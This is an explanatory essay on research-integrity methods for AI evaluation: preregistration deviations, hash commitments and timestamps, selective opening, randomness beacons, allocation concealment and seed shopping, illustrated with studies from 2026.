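A deviation that researchers disclose after seeing data can weaken the test, depending on whether the results could have prompted the change and whether the original analysis is still available for comparison. Following the plan exactly can also be worse than departing from it, as Karim and Keon's analysis of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, shows. In the registered analysis, Sol beat a simple scripted strategy by 0.28 points, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.53. That analysis treated 30 runs as independent, but Sol had chosen the same candidate in twelve of them. Two unregistered checks that allowed for the repetition widened the interval to include zero. Karim and Keon reported the registered result alongside the checks and called the lead uncertain.

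Zhu and Zhang froze the calibration-stage plan for their second round of experiments only after seeing two results from development, so they do not describe that round as fully fixed in advance. This deviation does limited damage because they had fixed the repeat-request test and its 99% threshold before running it, and the result was unfavorable to them.

Sakib also departed from a plan to run each experimental condition with a single computing provider. Both runs in each pair still used the same type of hardware and software, so comparisons within pairs remain valid. Comparisons across pairs are less reliable. When Sakib repeated one run on different hardware, its learning score was 0.902 instead of 0.852, a difference many times larger than the 0.003 effect in that condition. Sakib admits that the log of deviations does not have entries made at the time for all of the later changes, so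 readers have to rely partly on an account written afterwards.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, had the harshest rule of the four, under which any deviation made every claim in the study merely descriptive. They studied whether software that automatically searches for better prompts neglects the rarer answer when 80% of its practice questions have the same answer. In their plan, registered on 3 November 2026, they promised to log hashes of the exact text of every request before the first call of the replication stage. They never committed the lists of hashes. Instead, each evaluation saved its own hashes on their machine just before it made its calls. Xu and Chen disclosed the change beforehand but did not class it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pointed out in a review that the change was a deviation under their own rules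 and therefore made every claim descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the twelve claims were no longer labelled as having met their criteria.

That penalty seems too harsh for the fault. The missing lists would have let outsiders check that nobody had altered the requests partway through, and nothing suggests that anybody did. Treating a late hash like a switched outcome discards useful evidence and may tempt less scrupulous researchers to avoid calling anything a deviation. But if Xu and Chen had softened the rule after seeing five favourable results, they would have made the kind of choice that registration is meant to prevent. A better plan would have graded deviations in advance, for example by downgrading only the claims that a missed step could affect.

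The most damaging deviation is a silent one, in which the researcher changes the outcome or the exclusions after seeing the data and reports the study as though she had followed the plan. Readers then trust the 5% false-positive rate when the real one could be far higher, possibly above 60% if she used all the freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated. They would have been better off with no registration, since they might then have been more sceptical. They can detect the change only by comparing the paper with the plan, which is impossible if the plan is vague.

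### Models that change or disappear

A researcher who intends to follow her plan may be unable to. Companies withdraw models, and Zhu and Zhang report that one provider retired its undated model names in mid-2026. Another rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6, so the binding plan for the politeness experiment could not have been carried out with that provider. The documentation was also unreliable, and one model exceeded its supposedly hard limit on output length 39-fold.

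Other changes leave no visible sign. After the first mismatch, Zhu and Zhang repeated their ranking requests with four providers, and the typical share of identical rankings ranged from 74% to 88%. Some providers return a code meant to identify the version of the system behind each response, but one provider's code took 19 different values in a day, and another's never changed even though only 88% of the rankings matched. A dated model name is still worth registering because it normally fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but it does not fix the servers and software that run them. With a model on their own server, Zhu and Zhang got 98.7% agreement when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

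These figures probably overstate the problem for simpler experiments. Zhu and Zhang asked for rankings of ten candidates and counted even one swap as a mismatch. A yes-or-no label would probably change less often. But even a downloadable model can vary when other companies host it. Karim and Keon's requests to DeepSeek V3.1 went to five or six hosting companies, so their results for that model are an average over all of them.

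Researchers can prepare for some of this in the plan. Xu and Chen's plan allowed one change of graphics card before the replication stage, so when their original machine had no card free, they could move to another one without breaking the plan. Researchers using a hosted model can similarly name a fallback and decide what to do if their first choice becomes unavailable halfway through. In the politeness experiment, the cleanest rule would be to put all 400 questions to the fallback and report the unfinished run separately. Mixing polite and blunt questions in random order also helps, because an unannounced update is then likely to affect both conditions about equally. Vaccaro also recommends archiving every prompt and response so that others can recheck the analysis even if nobody can repeat the experiment.

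### Does registration stifle discovery?

Many interesting findings about AI systems began as surprises, and critics worry that researchers who must follow a plan will make fewer such discoveries. Vaccaro accepts the concern but replies that researchers who register a plan can still explore and report unexpected findings, as long as they label them as unplanned. A surprise that later passes a registered test is more convincing than one presented as if it had been predicted.

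Zhu and Zhang's study supports this reply. They set out to study partial solutions, and discovered the instability of hosted models only because the model failed their registered thresholds. They first called the problem "overnight drift" because they thought the service had changed from one day to the next. They then registered a test of that theory, and the theory failed, since repeats agreed almost as often on different days (80.0%) as on the same day (80.5%). A second test over five more days gave nearly the same result. Without the follow-up, they might have published a plausible but wrong explanation.

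The objection still has some force where reviewers treat exploratory work as second-rate, because researchers then have a reason to present it as confirmatory or avoid doing it. This problem comes from how journals and conferences reward research, and they could make it worse by requiring registration for every study.

### Is sharing the code enough?

Publishing code is not a full substitute for registration, because the code does not show which configurations the researcher discarded. Machine-learning researchers often argue that it is enough, since anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment for a few dollars. A sceptic could also test alternative configurations, but Vaccaro points out that reviewers have deadlines and computing costs add up, so in practice few will. The original researcher already knows what she tried and can disclose it with almost no effort.

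Rerunning code can also reproduce a mistake. Xu and Chen began their project after an automated search seemed to have greatly improved a small model's answers about ageing, and the gain held up on a second batch of questions. But their software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. The second batch could not expose this because it went through the same software. They found the fault by inspecting the inputs and checking that each request was the expected length. A registered plan would not have revealed it either, so researchers have good reason to publish their code and logs as well as their plan.

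## How hashes and timestamps show that a plan or dataset existed by a given date

Readers can rely on a plan or a log only if they know when it existed and that nobody has changed it since. Depositing the full text with a public registry establishes both. But a researcher may not want competitors to copy her plan or the people running the experiment to see the allocation table, and some data are too sensitive to publish. In those cases she can publish just a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and release the file later.

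### From a hash to a commitment

The most common hash function for this purpose is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In an example from the documentation for falsify, a tool that records the pass mark of an AI evaluation before the evaluation runs, a file requiring an accuracy of at least 0.85 has a hash beginning 9cb2a71b. If someone lowers the requirement to 0.80, the hash begins 77559d46 and the tool reports tampering.

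In cryptography, a commitment is a published value that ties its author to a hidden file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says a commitment must be binding, meaning its author cannot feasibly produce two different files that match it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the file. A plain SHA-256 hash is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, but it isn't hiding when the file is easy to guess.

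Allocation tables are often easy to guess. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether language models write more similar programs from structured instructions than from ordinary prose. The experiment had 16 pairs of slots, and a random bit for each pair decided which slot got the structured version, so there were only 2^16 = 65,536 possible tables. If a researcher published a plain hash of a table like this, anyone who knew its format could hash every possible table on a laptop in about a second to find the match.

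The researcher can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random string, to the file before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, a snooper would have to try up to 2^256 salts for each version of the table, which is impossible in practice. Written plans can need a salt too, because a rival who has seen a draft of the politeness plan and lacks only the final threshold could hash the draft with every plausible threshold until one of the hashes matched.

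The full procedure has six steps:

1. Put the file in a fixed format, including the order of fields, the character encoding and the line endings. Otherwise a text editor can change the hash without changing a word.
2. Generate a random salt of a fixed length, such as 32 bytes, and store it safely.
3. Compute c = SHA-256(salt ‖ file), where ‖ means joining the two end to end.
4. Publish c in a place that gives it a trustworthy date.
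5. After the experiment, publish the file and the salt.
6. Anyone can now repeat step 3 and check that the result equals c.

The salt needs a fixed length because the hash doesn't record where the salt ends and the file begins. Otherwise, a researcher could claim that the first line of her plan was part of the salt and present a shorter plan with the same hash. She also has to keep the salt, since without it she can't prove what she committed to.

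### Where the date comes from

A hash does not contain a date. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI coding assistants drift away from their usual manner during long sessions. They released 15 planning documents with a SHA-256 hash for each, and they state that the hashes show the documents are unaltered, not that they came before the data. Their evidence for the order is the date they wrote themselves at the top of each document. Thirteen documents have a lock date between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are drafts awaiting a signature.

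For anonymous review, Ding and colleagues replaced the author line in six documents with a placeholder, so those six copies fail the integrity check even though the plans are the same. All 15 originals pass. Hashing the author line separately would have avoided the failures.

To date a hash convincingly, a researcher needs evidence that she doesn't control. The main options differ in whom the reader has to trust:

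| Source of the date | How it works | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | A registry stores the plan and records when it arrived | The registry |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | A timestamp authority signs the hash together with the current time | The authority and the security of its signing key |
| OpenTimestamps | A service combines many hashes into one and anchors it in a Bitcoin block | The Bitcoin blockchain, whose block times are approximate |
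| Transparency log, such as Rekor | An operator adds the hash to a public log and signs the log's current state | The operator, although anyone who keeps earlier signed states can detect a rewrite |
| Git commit | The researcher's own computer records the date | The researcher, who can set any date she likes |

OpenTimestamps involves a delay because the timestamp has to be recorded in a Bitcoin block. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, timestamped a plan for each step of the study. For four steps, the block came before the first results. For three others, it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, so only Gracia's own logs show that those plans came first. A researcher can avoid this problem by waiting for the block before starting, or by also getting an RFC 3161 timestamp, which is available almost immediately. Panossian used both methods.

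Many AI researchers instead rely on git, a program that records successive versions of files. Each saved version, or commit, includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old version changes all the later ones. But a researcher can rebuild the history with new dates, and outsiders can't tell unless they have an earlier copy. Pushing the commits to a public host before the experiment helps if the host keeps its own record of when they arrived.

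Several recent studies rely only on their own git history to date their plans. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists eleven hashed plans, the first committed 77 minutes before its data. *LuthorSQL* (2026), on a model that turns questions into database queries, reports that one registration first entered the repository in the same commit as its results. Even an unaltered git history can't show which came first for that experiment. The researchers say they will use an external registry in future.

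*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports 37 predictions committed to a private repository, with no outside timestamp. Only 32 of the 83 conditions in those predictions were met. Backdating seems unlikely, because someone inventing predictions afterwards would probably have given herself a better record, but that argument wouldn't help a researcher whose predictions had all come true.

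Anonymous review can hide even this weak evidence. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stored memory helps an AI agent with a later task. They say they fixed each registered analysis before the relevant data existed, but they withheld the commit identifiers to protect their anonymity. Readers can check the timing only after the authors reveal their identities, which is too late for the reviewers. An RFC 3161 or OpenTimestamps proof would have avoided this conflict, because it can show that a hash existed by a given date without identifying who submitted it.

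### What follows from a timestamp

If a commitment has a trustworthy timestamp, and the file and salt a researcher later publishes reproduce that commitment, then the file existed by the time of the timestamp. Data may also have existed by then, and the researcher may have committed to other files. *Proof of Process* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that a timestamp does not show how a document developed before that moment.

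To show that a plan preceded the data, a researcher also needs evidence that the data came later. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes a study with 17 registered stages, for which the researchers published hashes of all 16 planning documents. Their only record of when the documents were written was the file times on their own computer, and they point out that depositing the documents later can't prove those dates. They then searched their session logs. The first session in which they asked a Claude model about either of the study's two benchmarks began nine minutes after they had saved the first plan. In the 1,504 earlier sessions, the benchmarks appeared only in two requests to review an unrelated manuscript.

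These logs make an honest mistake unlikely, because the researchers would probably have noticed an earlier run. They are weaker evidence against fraud, because the researchers kept the logs themselves and there are none for the sessions with OpenAI's GPT model. An outside timestamp on the first plan would have established the date of the plan but not of the data.

Panossian's study has better evidence that the plan came before the allocation. The allocation depended on random numbers that a public service, called a randomness beacon, issued only after Panossian had timestamped the plan, so the final allocation could not have existed when Panossian wrote the plan. But a beacon cannot rule out that a researcher privately tried both versions of the instructions beforehand.

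Registration forms usually deal with this problem by asking researchers whether any data have already been collected. The *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* begins with this question, and researchers can answer no, yes (which the form discourages), or "It's complicated". As with the attestation in Vaccaro's template, readers have to rely on the researcher's honesty, because the timestamp shows only when the answer was given.

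### PRML and the pass mark of an evaluation

The falsify tool uses a format called PRML, in which a developer writes a file before an evaluation that records a metric, a threshold, a dataset hash, a random seed and a few other details. The tool converts the file to a fixed format and hashes it. A public registry can then add an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in the Rekor log. The file becomes public by default, but developers can publish only the hash and timestamps. In one example, a developer fixed six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run of a test of an AI text watermark. The published results met 8 of the 12 resulting criteria and missed 4.

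In a funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, PRML's creator writes that it "proves the bar was locked first". This overstates what the tool can show. Its receipts correctly include a warning that they don't establish that the run happened after the timestamp. The creator is seeking $13,000 to develop a standard link between the commitment and evidence from the run, which would address this gap. A second appeal, *independent cryptographic review of prml*, seeks money for outsiders to check, among other things, whether one hidden commitment could be opened as two different sets of criteria. One person wrote the specification and all four implementations, so agreement among the implementations is limited evidence that the design is sound.

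PRML's creator describes its adoption as close to zero, and will stop active development if nobody requires a PRML receipt, pays for one or builds the format into an evaluation framework by 1 February 2027. The need for such a tool may also be narrower than it seems. One assurance firm told the creator that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A client with a copy of the plan doesn't need a cryptographic proof, but a regulator or customer who wasn't involved in the assessment might.

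### Hashes of data

Committing to a plan does not prevent a researcher from changing the data. In *Data-NoMAD*, Gordon, Samii and Su (2025) use an imaginary experiment on political advertising to show how small a change could make a result significant. In the control group, 32 of 48 people say they intend to vote, compared with 40 of 52 in the treatment group, and the difference isn't significant (p = 0.26). Changing four control-group answers from yes to no lowers p to 0.047.

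Data-NoMAD is a web service that would detect this change. After a survey closes, it fetches the responses directly from the survey platform, hashes each column, stores the hashes, and only then gives the researcher a copy. Later, anyone can upload the published dataset and get a list of the columns that have been removed, added or altered. Because each column has its own hash, the researcher can delete names and addresses without affecting the check on the other columns.

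The service can also replace each respondent's IP address with a salted hash. Other researchers can then see whether many responses came from one address without learning what it was. Without the salt, a computer could hash all 4.3 billion or so IPv4 addresses and find the match.

Data-NoMAD cannot detect answers that someone invented while filling in the survey. It is better at detecting changes made on the platform before the download. One of the two platforms it supports labels any responses that a researcher has imported, and both let the service recover the original version of edited answers. But researchers with administrator access can permanently delete responses without leaving a record, which Gordon and colleagues consider the biggest remaining weakness. In their example, deleting seven participants with inconvenient answers gives p = 0.038.

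In an AI experiment, researchers can hash every prompt and raw output as soon as it exists, along with the log of each run. Hashing the files again later reveals any edits made since. When Panossian did this for 1,280 result files from one stage, all of them matched the stored values. But the hashes can't prove that a response came from the model, because the researcher's own program normally sends the prompts and saves the responses. A researcher could invent a response, hash it a second later and pass every check.

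A model provider could do what the survey platform does in Data-NoMAD. For each request, Panossian retrieved the provider's record of the input as well as the finished response. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but outsiders still have to trust the researcher's copy of that record. If providers signed each response together with the prompt, model version and time, outsiders could check the record independently.

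Hashes are even less useful for detecting omitted runs. Suppose a researcher repeats the politeness experiment 20 times and hashes only the run that worked. Every file she publishes will be genuine and match its hash. She could instead keep a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and publish the latest hash regularly. Removing a run from the middle would break the chain. But she could still run the experiment without logging it.

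*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, reduces the incentive to hide runs. It sets a total error budget in advance, and every confirmatory audit that is started uses part of it, even if never finished. If a 5% budget were split evenly among five audits, each would have to reach a threshold of 1%. Abandoning the first four would leave the fifth at 1%, so starting again would bring no advantage. This only works if someone else counts the starts. An evaluator controls the private reference data and final scores, which makes a secret official audit difficult.

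### Committing to several plans and revealing one

In selective opening, a researcher commits to several plans in private and reveals only the one that the results support. In the politeness experiment, she could timestamp one plan predicting that polite wording helps and another predicting that it hurts, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If wording makes no difference, there is a 10% chance that one of the two plans succeeds. She can then publish that plan with a valid hash and timestamp, and readers will think the false-positive rate was 5%.

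Committing to more sets of predictions raises the chance that one set is entirely correct. For a study with ten yes-or-no predictions, 1,024 commitments cover every possible combination of results, so one is certain to match. A computer can produce them all in an instant. The salt makes the extra commitments easier to conceal, because nobody else can tell what the unopened ones contain.

A researcher can also do this with an ordinary registry if it allows private plans. *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, from the Open Science Framework (OSF), explains that researchers can embargo a registration, which keeps it private for a limited time. At AsPredicted, a plan can stay private forever. Researchers have legitimate reasons for privacy, and the guide *preregistration* mentions the risk that others will copy an idea. But permanent privacy also lets a researcher hide the plans they didn't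 use.

One remedy is a single public log for each researcher, with numbered entries whose contents can stay hidden. If a researcher committed to 20 plans and revealed one, readers could see that and ask about the other 19. Some honest researchers would have hidden entries from abandoned projects, so a hidden entry should prompt a question but isn't proof of misconduct. A dishonest researcher could register the extra plans under a colleague's name, which is harder to prevent.

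*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) follows part of this approach. Gracia has committed to six lists of medical research topics that a detection program predicts will grow quickly, and will judge them in 2029 and 2030. In the two newest lists, each line has its own 16-byte salt, so Gracia can reveal one prediction without revealing the others. Gracia also declares any withdrawn list in a later record. But these records are private, so readers can't yet count the lists themselves.

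A registry that holds the full text of private plans could compare those from the same author and flag any two that differ only in their prediction. A log of salted hashes does not allow this check, because the hashes of two nearly identical plans look unrelated. Registries could also put an end date on every embargo, so that unused plans eventually become public, though possibly years after the paper. It would be better to release all of a researcher's plans for the same study as soon as she makes one of them public.

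*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a protocol, NoCherry, that stops researchers from choosing what to reveal. The owner of a private dataset commits to every item separately, and several independent servers record the commitment. A few seconds later, a randomness beacon issues a number that determines which items she must reveal. If she can't or won't open one of them, she fails the audit. A researcher could use the same method to let outsiders inspect a random sample of her hashed transcripts without publishing them all.

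The chance of catching a problem depends on how common it is. If k of n items are bad and the beacon picks m of the n, the chance of picking at least one bad item is 1 − C(n−k, m)/C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. If a researcher has 1,000 transcripts, 10 of them fabricated, and has to reveal 100, inspectors have a 65% chance of catching at least one fabricated transcript, assuming they recognise one when they see it. With 50 fabricated transcripts the chance is above 99%, and with one it is 10%.

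Selective opening can defeat this check too. The researcher can commit to the same transcripts several times with different salts, wait for each selection, and publish only a commitment whose selection misses the fabricated transcripts. If each selection has probability P of catching her, her chance of escaping after g attempts is 1 − P^g. With 10 fabricated transcripts, five attempts raise that chance from 35% to 88%. With 50, they raise it only from 0.45% to 2.2%, so repeated attempts add most to her chance when few transcripts are fabricated.

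An early draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, has servers report how many commitments each signing key has recently made. Since anyone can create a new key, this catches only careless cheats. The 2026 paper adds a stronger rule. The researcher and her auditors agree in advance on a name for the commitment and a list of servers, and each server refuses a second commitment under that name. The auditors require a receipt from every server on the list, so one honest server is enough to prevent the researcher from making two acceptable commitments.

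The auditors also ask the servers directly what each has registered. Otherwise, the researcher could see an unfavourable selection, claim that a server had failed and start again under a new name. That claim would be believable, because in one of the paper's tests only 39 of 70 commitments went through at all three servers. However, the stricter rule means that a real technical failure can make an honest audit fail.

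Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol samples only the items a researcher has committed to, so it cannot select a transcript she left out. Finding such omissions takes a separate check. For an experiment on a commercial model, for example, auditors could compare the number of committed transcripts with the provider's billing records.

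## How allocation tables are drawn, committed and kept hidden

Once a researcher has committed to an allocation table, others can detect a mismatch if she moves people or questions from one condition to another. But the commitment doesn't show that she drew the table at random, or that she kept it hidden from people who could act on it.

### Random, concealed and checkable tables

An allocation table is random if chance alone decides which unit gets which condition. It is concealed if the people who could act on upcoming assignments, such as those who enrol participants, can't learn them in advance. It is checkable if outsiders can confirm that it came from the announced procedure and that nobody picked it from several candidates. These properties can conflict, though researchers often treat them as one. If a table is computed from public numbers, anyone can recompute it, including staff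 who are not supposed to know it.

Concealment matters most when participants join one at a time. Suppose a company gives a random half of its new recruits an AI assistant, and the manager who enrols them knows that the next person enrolled will get one. If she wants the assistant to look good, she can delay a weak recruit by a day and enrol a strong one first. Every assignment still comes from the random table, but the two groups are no longer alike. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Allocation concealment in randomised trials*, argue that without concealment, a random sequence should make little difference.

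Some clinicians have tried hard to learn the next assignment. Heaton's blog post *ROBERT* (2019), about proving that a trial was random, retells two cases that Schulz and Grimes described. One researcher took an unusually thick sealed envelope to the hospital's X-ray department to read it against the bright lights. Another clinician searched the chief investigator's office at night for the master list.

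*Allocation concealment and blinding*, a guide in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, accepts numbered opaque envelopes and central telephone or web services as adequate concealment, but considers the central services generally more secure. It also warns that staff may guess assignments if the table uses blocks of a fixed size. For example, if every block of four patients has two treatments and two controls, and the first two in a block get the treatment, the next two must be controls.

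Blinding is a separate safeguard, applied after assignment, that keeps participants, graders or analysts from knowing who got which condition. Researchers testing an AI assistant can conceal upcoming assignments, but they can't blind the participants, who will notice whether they have an assistant.

### The medical evidence on concealment

Medical researchers have tested whether poor concealment matters by comparing trials of similar treatments. Thomas Chalmers and colleagues published an early comparison in 1983. According to the James Lind Library, they found that effects were larger and more often statistically significant in trials where doctors could learn the assignment before deciding whether to enroll a patient.

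Schulz and colleagues measured the effect of allocation concealment in *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), using 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. They compared odds ratios, the odds of an outcome in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. Compared with well-concealed trials, inadequately concealed trials exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, and trials with unclear concealment exaggerated it by 30%. If well-concealed trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80 for a complication, inadequately concealed ones would give about 0.47, making a modestly effective treatment look very effective.

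Later studies found much smaller differences. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled seven studies and estimated an average exaggeration of 10%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 16%. The estimate was 20% for subjective outcomes such as pain, and there was little sign of bias for deaths or other objective outcomes. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) estimated 8% from a collection of 2,443 trials, but did not find consistently more bias for subjective outcomes than for mortality.

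The pattern does not appear everywhere. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 studies of this kind, reports that poor or unclear concealment was associated with significantly larger effects in 11 of 18 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only one of six analyses of continuous outcomes. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average across 46 meta-analyses (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.04).

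An exaggeration of 8% to 10% is therefore a better guide than the original 41%, and it may not be due to poor concealment alone. Reviewers judged only 6% of the trials in Savović and colleagues' collection to have a high risk of bias from poor concealment. Another 52% were unclear, so the comparison is largely between trials that described their concealment well and trials that didn't. Teams that report badly may also make other mistakes. Trials with good concealment had about ten times the odds of having a properly generated random sequence, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

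When a language model is the subject of an experiment, a script usually assigns the prompts and nobody decides which question to enrol next. Concealing the allocation table therefore matters less, and the greater danger is that the researcher chose the table herself.

### Seed shopping

A computer draws an allocation table from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed and program always give the same table. Seed shopping means drawing tables from several seeds and keeping the one that gives the result the researcher wants. Others can reproduce the table from a published seed, but they can't learn from it how many seeds the researcher tried. Heaton imagines a researcher who says he used the seed 816101298 because it is his lucky number.

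In most trials with people, an experimenter shopping for a favorable allocation table doesn't know the outcomes when she draws it. At best, she can find one that puts, say, more of the skilled participants in the treatment group. With a language model, she can collect the responses under both conditions and calculate the result of every table before choosing one.

Suppose the chatbot in the politeness experiment ignores tone and answers the same 240 of the 400 questions correctly either way. The researcher learns this by privately asking every question in both wordings. She then has a computer draw random tables until one puts 130 of those 240 questions in the polite half. When she runs the experiment with that table, the chatbot answers 130 polite questions and 110 blunt ones correctly, and p is about 0.04. These are the same figures that made politeness look helpful, but here the table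 produced the whole difference.

If there is no effect, each new table has about a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. As with repeated tests, the chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of tables, to 51% for 14, 90% for 45 and 99% for 90. If the researcher will accept only a result in favour of politeness, the chance per table is about 2.5%, and she needs 28 tables for an even chance of getting one. A stricter threshold barely slows her down. At p < 0.005, an even chance of a significant difference in either direction takes 139 tables, which a laptop can draw in well under a second.

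Responses can vary between runs, so the official run may not match the private one exactly. But a table that favoured polite wording in the private run will probably still favour it in the official one, because questions that are hard in one run tend to be hard in the next.

### Three ways to draw a table

With a private seed, the researcher picks a number, uses it to generate the table, runs the experiment, and publishes the seed and code with the results. Anyone can then rerun the code and confirm that it produces the same table, but readers have to trust that the researcher tried only one seed.

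Heaton proposes taking the choice of seed away from the researcher. She sorts the participants' names alphabetically, hashes the list and uses the hash as the seed, so she needs no outside service. She admits she could still get new tables by respelling names or adding and removing participants. Four villages with two accepted spellings each would give her 16 tables. In an experiment on a language model, she could get a new table by adding a comma to one of the questions.

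To commit to an allocation table, the researcher draws it, publishes a salted and timestamped hash of it before the experiment, and reveals the table and salt afterwards. She can't change the assignments after seeing the official results, and the graders can't read the table until she reveals it. But she may have drawn several tables and chosen the one she preferred before hashing it, and the hash will still match. Having an independent statistician draw and keep the table makes this less likely, though readers then have to trust the statistician.

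A randomness beacon issues a public number that the researcher can't choose or know beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that, according to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, issues a 512-bit number about once a minute. Each of these releases, called a pulse, has an index number, a time and a signature, and past pulses stay public. NIST gives clinical trials as its first example of how to use the beacon. Applied to an allocation table, its general procedure works like this:

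1. The researcher writes a statement S that fixes the ordered list of units, the program that turns a seed into a table, and the exact future pulse she will use.
2. She publishes S, or a timestamped commitment to it, before that pulse.
3. The beacon issues the pulse, which contains the random number R.
4. She computes the seed Z = Hash(S ‖ R) and runs the program.
5. Once S is public, anyone can repeat step 4 and check the table.

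She can't know R when she fixes S, and she has nothing left to choose after the pulse, so the procedure prevents seed shopping within a single plan.

Readers have to trust the beacon. *SoK*, a survey of public randomness by Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic, points out that when one organisation runs a beacon, nobody else can check that its numbers are random, and the organisation can withhold a number. Drand is alternative software that lets servers in several organisations produce each number jointly. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* describes the consortium that operates such a network, and drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability of our brand new* (2023) reports that the network had 23 servers in October 2023. Few researchers could persuade a national standards agency to rig a number, so for most experiments an outage is a more realistic worry than fraud by the operator.

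The plan has to say exactly what happens in an outage, because a researcher who may switch pulses whenever a download fails can see a table she dislikes, claim a failure and draw again. Panossian allowed no alternative pulse and would have stopped the trial if the only download had failed. A less strict rule would be to use the next pulse if the chosen one is missing from the beacon's public record, which outsiders can check.

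A beacon makes concealment harder, because anyone who has S can compute the table as soon as the pulse appears. NIST suggests adding a commitment to a secret value to S and deriving the seed from both that secret and R. Staff then can't compute the table, and even a dishonest beacon operator couldn't predict it. Whoever holds the secret can still compute the table, so that person shouldn't also enrol participants or grade their work.

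| Procedure | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private seed | Presenting a table that the program did not produce | Seed shopping | The researcher |
| Committed table | Changing the table after the commitment | Shopping before the commitment, or committing to several tables | Whoever drew the table, and the source of the timestamp |
| Beacon number issued after the plan | Choosing a seed for that plan | Abandoning the plan and sealing another | The beacon, the source of the timestamp, and the researcher's account of any other plans |

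### Abandoning a draw and starting again

A researcher who already has the chatbot's responses can seal a plan, wait for the pulse, compute the table and see what result it gives. If she dislikes the result, she can abandon the plan and seal a new one. With one pulse a minute, she would have an even chance of getting a false positive within about 15 minutes.

She can also do it with a single pulse. The seed depends on S as well as R, so 14 plans that differ only by a comma give 14 different tables. She can timestamp all 14 plans in advance and later reveal only one. The beacon does not prevent this selective opening.

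Kavousi and colleagues describe a similar weakness, which they call the last actor attack, in beacons that combine numbers from several contributors. A contributor who waits until the others have revealed their numbers can work out the final result and, if she dislikes it, withhold her own number. A researcher who can drop a sealed plan unnoticed can likewise reject a result she dislikes, however good the beacon is.

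The remedies for selective opening, such as a public log of every sealed plan, work here too. A colleague outside the team could also hold the plan and draw the table once.

Researchers may have honest reasons to start again, such as finding a bug in the program. Panossian disclosed three abandoned attempts at sealing before the one used. Abandoning a plan before its pulse is harmless, because no table exists yet. If a researcher abandons a plan afterwards, she should publish the rejected table too, so readers can work out what it would have shown.

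### When an experiment needs a table

The simplest defence against seed shopping, where possible, is to run every item in every condition. The researcher then doesn't need random assignment, so she has no allocation table to manipulate. In the politeness experiment, she could ask all 400 questions both ways, starting a new conversation each time, and compare the two answers to each question.

This paired design is also more precise. Suppose politeness turns 60 of the 400 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 to 14.3. The interval for the same gain was 0.4 to 19.6 when each question got only one wording. Part of the improvement comes from having twice as many responses, but 400 polite and 400 blunt answers to different questions would still give a wider interval, from about 3.2 to 16.8.

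Pairing doesn't work when the first condition changes how a unit responds to the second. For example, someone who has learned a laboratory technique with a chatbot's help can't unlearn it before trying it without one. The same problem arises with an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks, unless the researcher can restore it to a saved state before each condition. If she can't, she should randomly assign each agent to a single condition, with agents that share a memory assigned to the same one.

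Even a paired design needs a random run order, because the provider may update the model partway through. The researcher could send the two versions of each question one after the other and randomize which goes first. A private seed is usually enough, since trying different seeds to get a preferred order helps only someone who can predict how the service will change.

Graders should work from a table that hides the conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the outputs, and using graders who have no other role in the study. These steps don't always blind graders, who may recognise AI-written text by its style. When a model judges pairs of answers, the researcher can show it each pair in both orders, in separate calls, instead of randomising their positions.

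### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with people that used a random, concealed and checkable allocation table. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a non-pathogenic virus. One group had the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had the internet with AI tools blocked.

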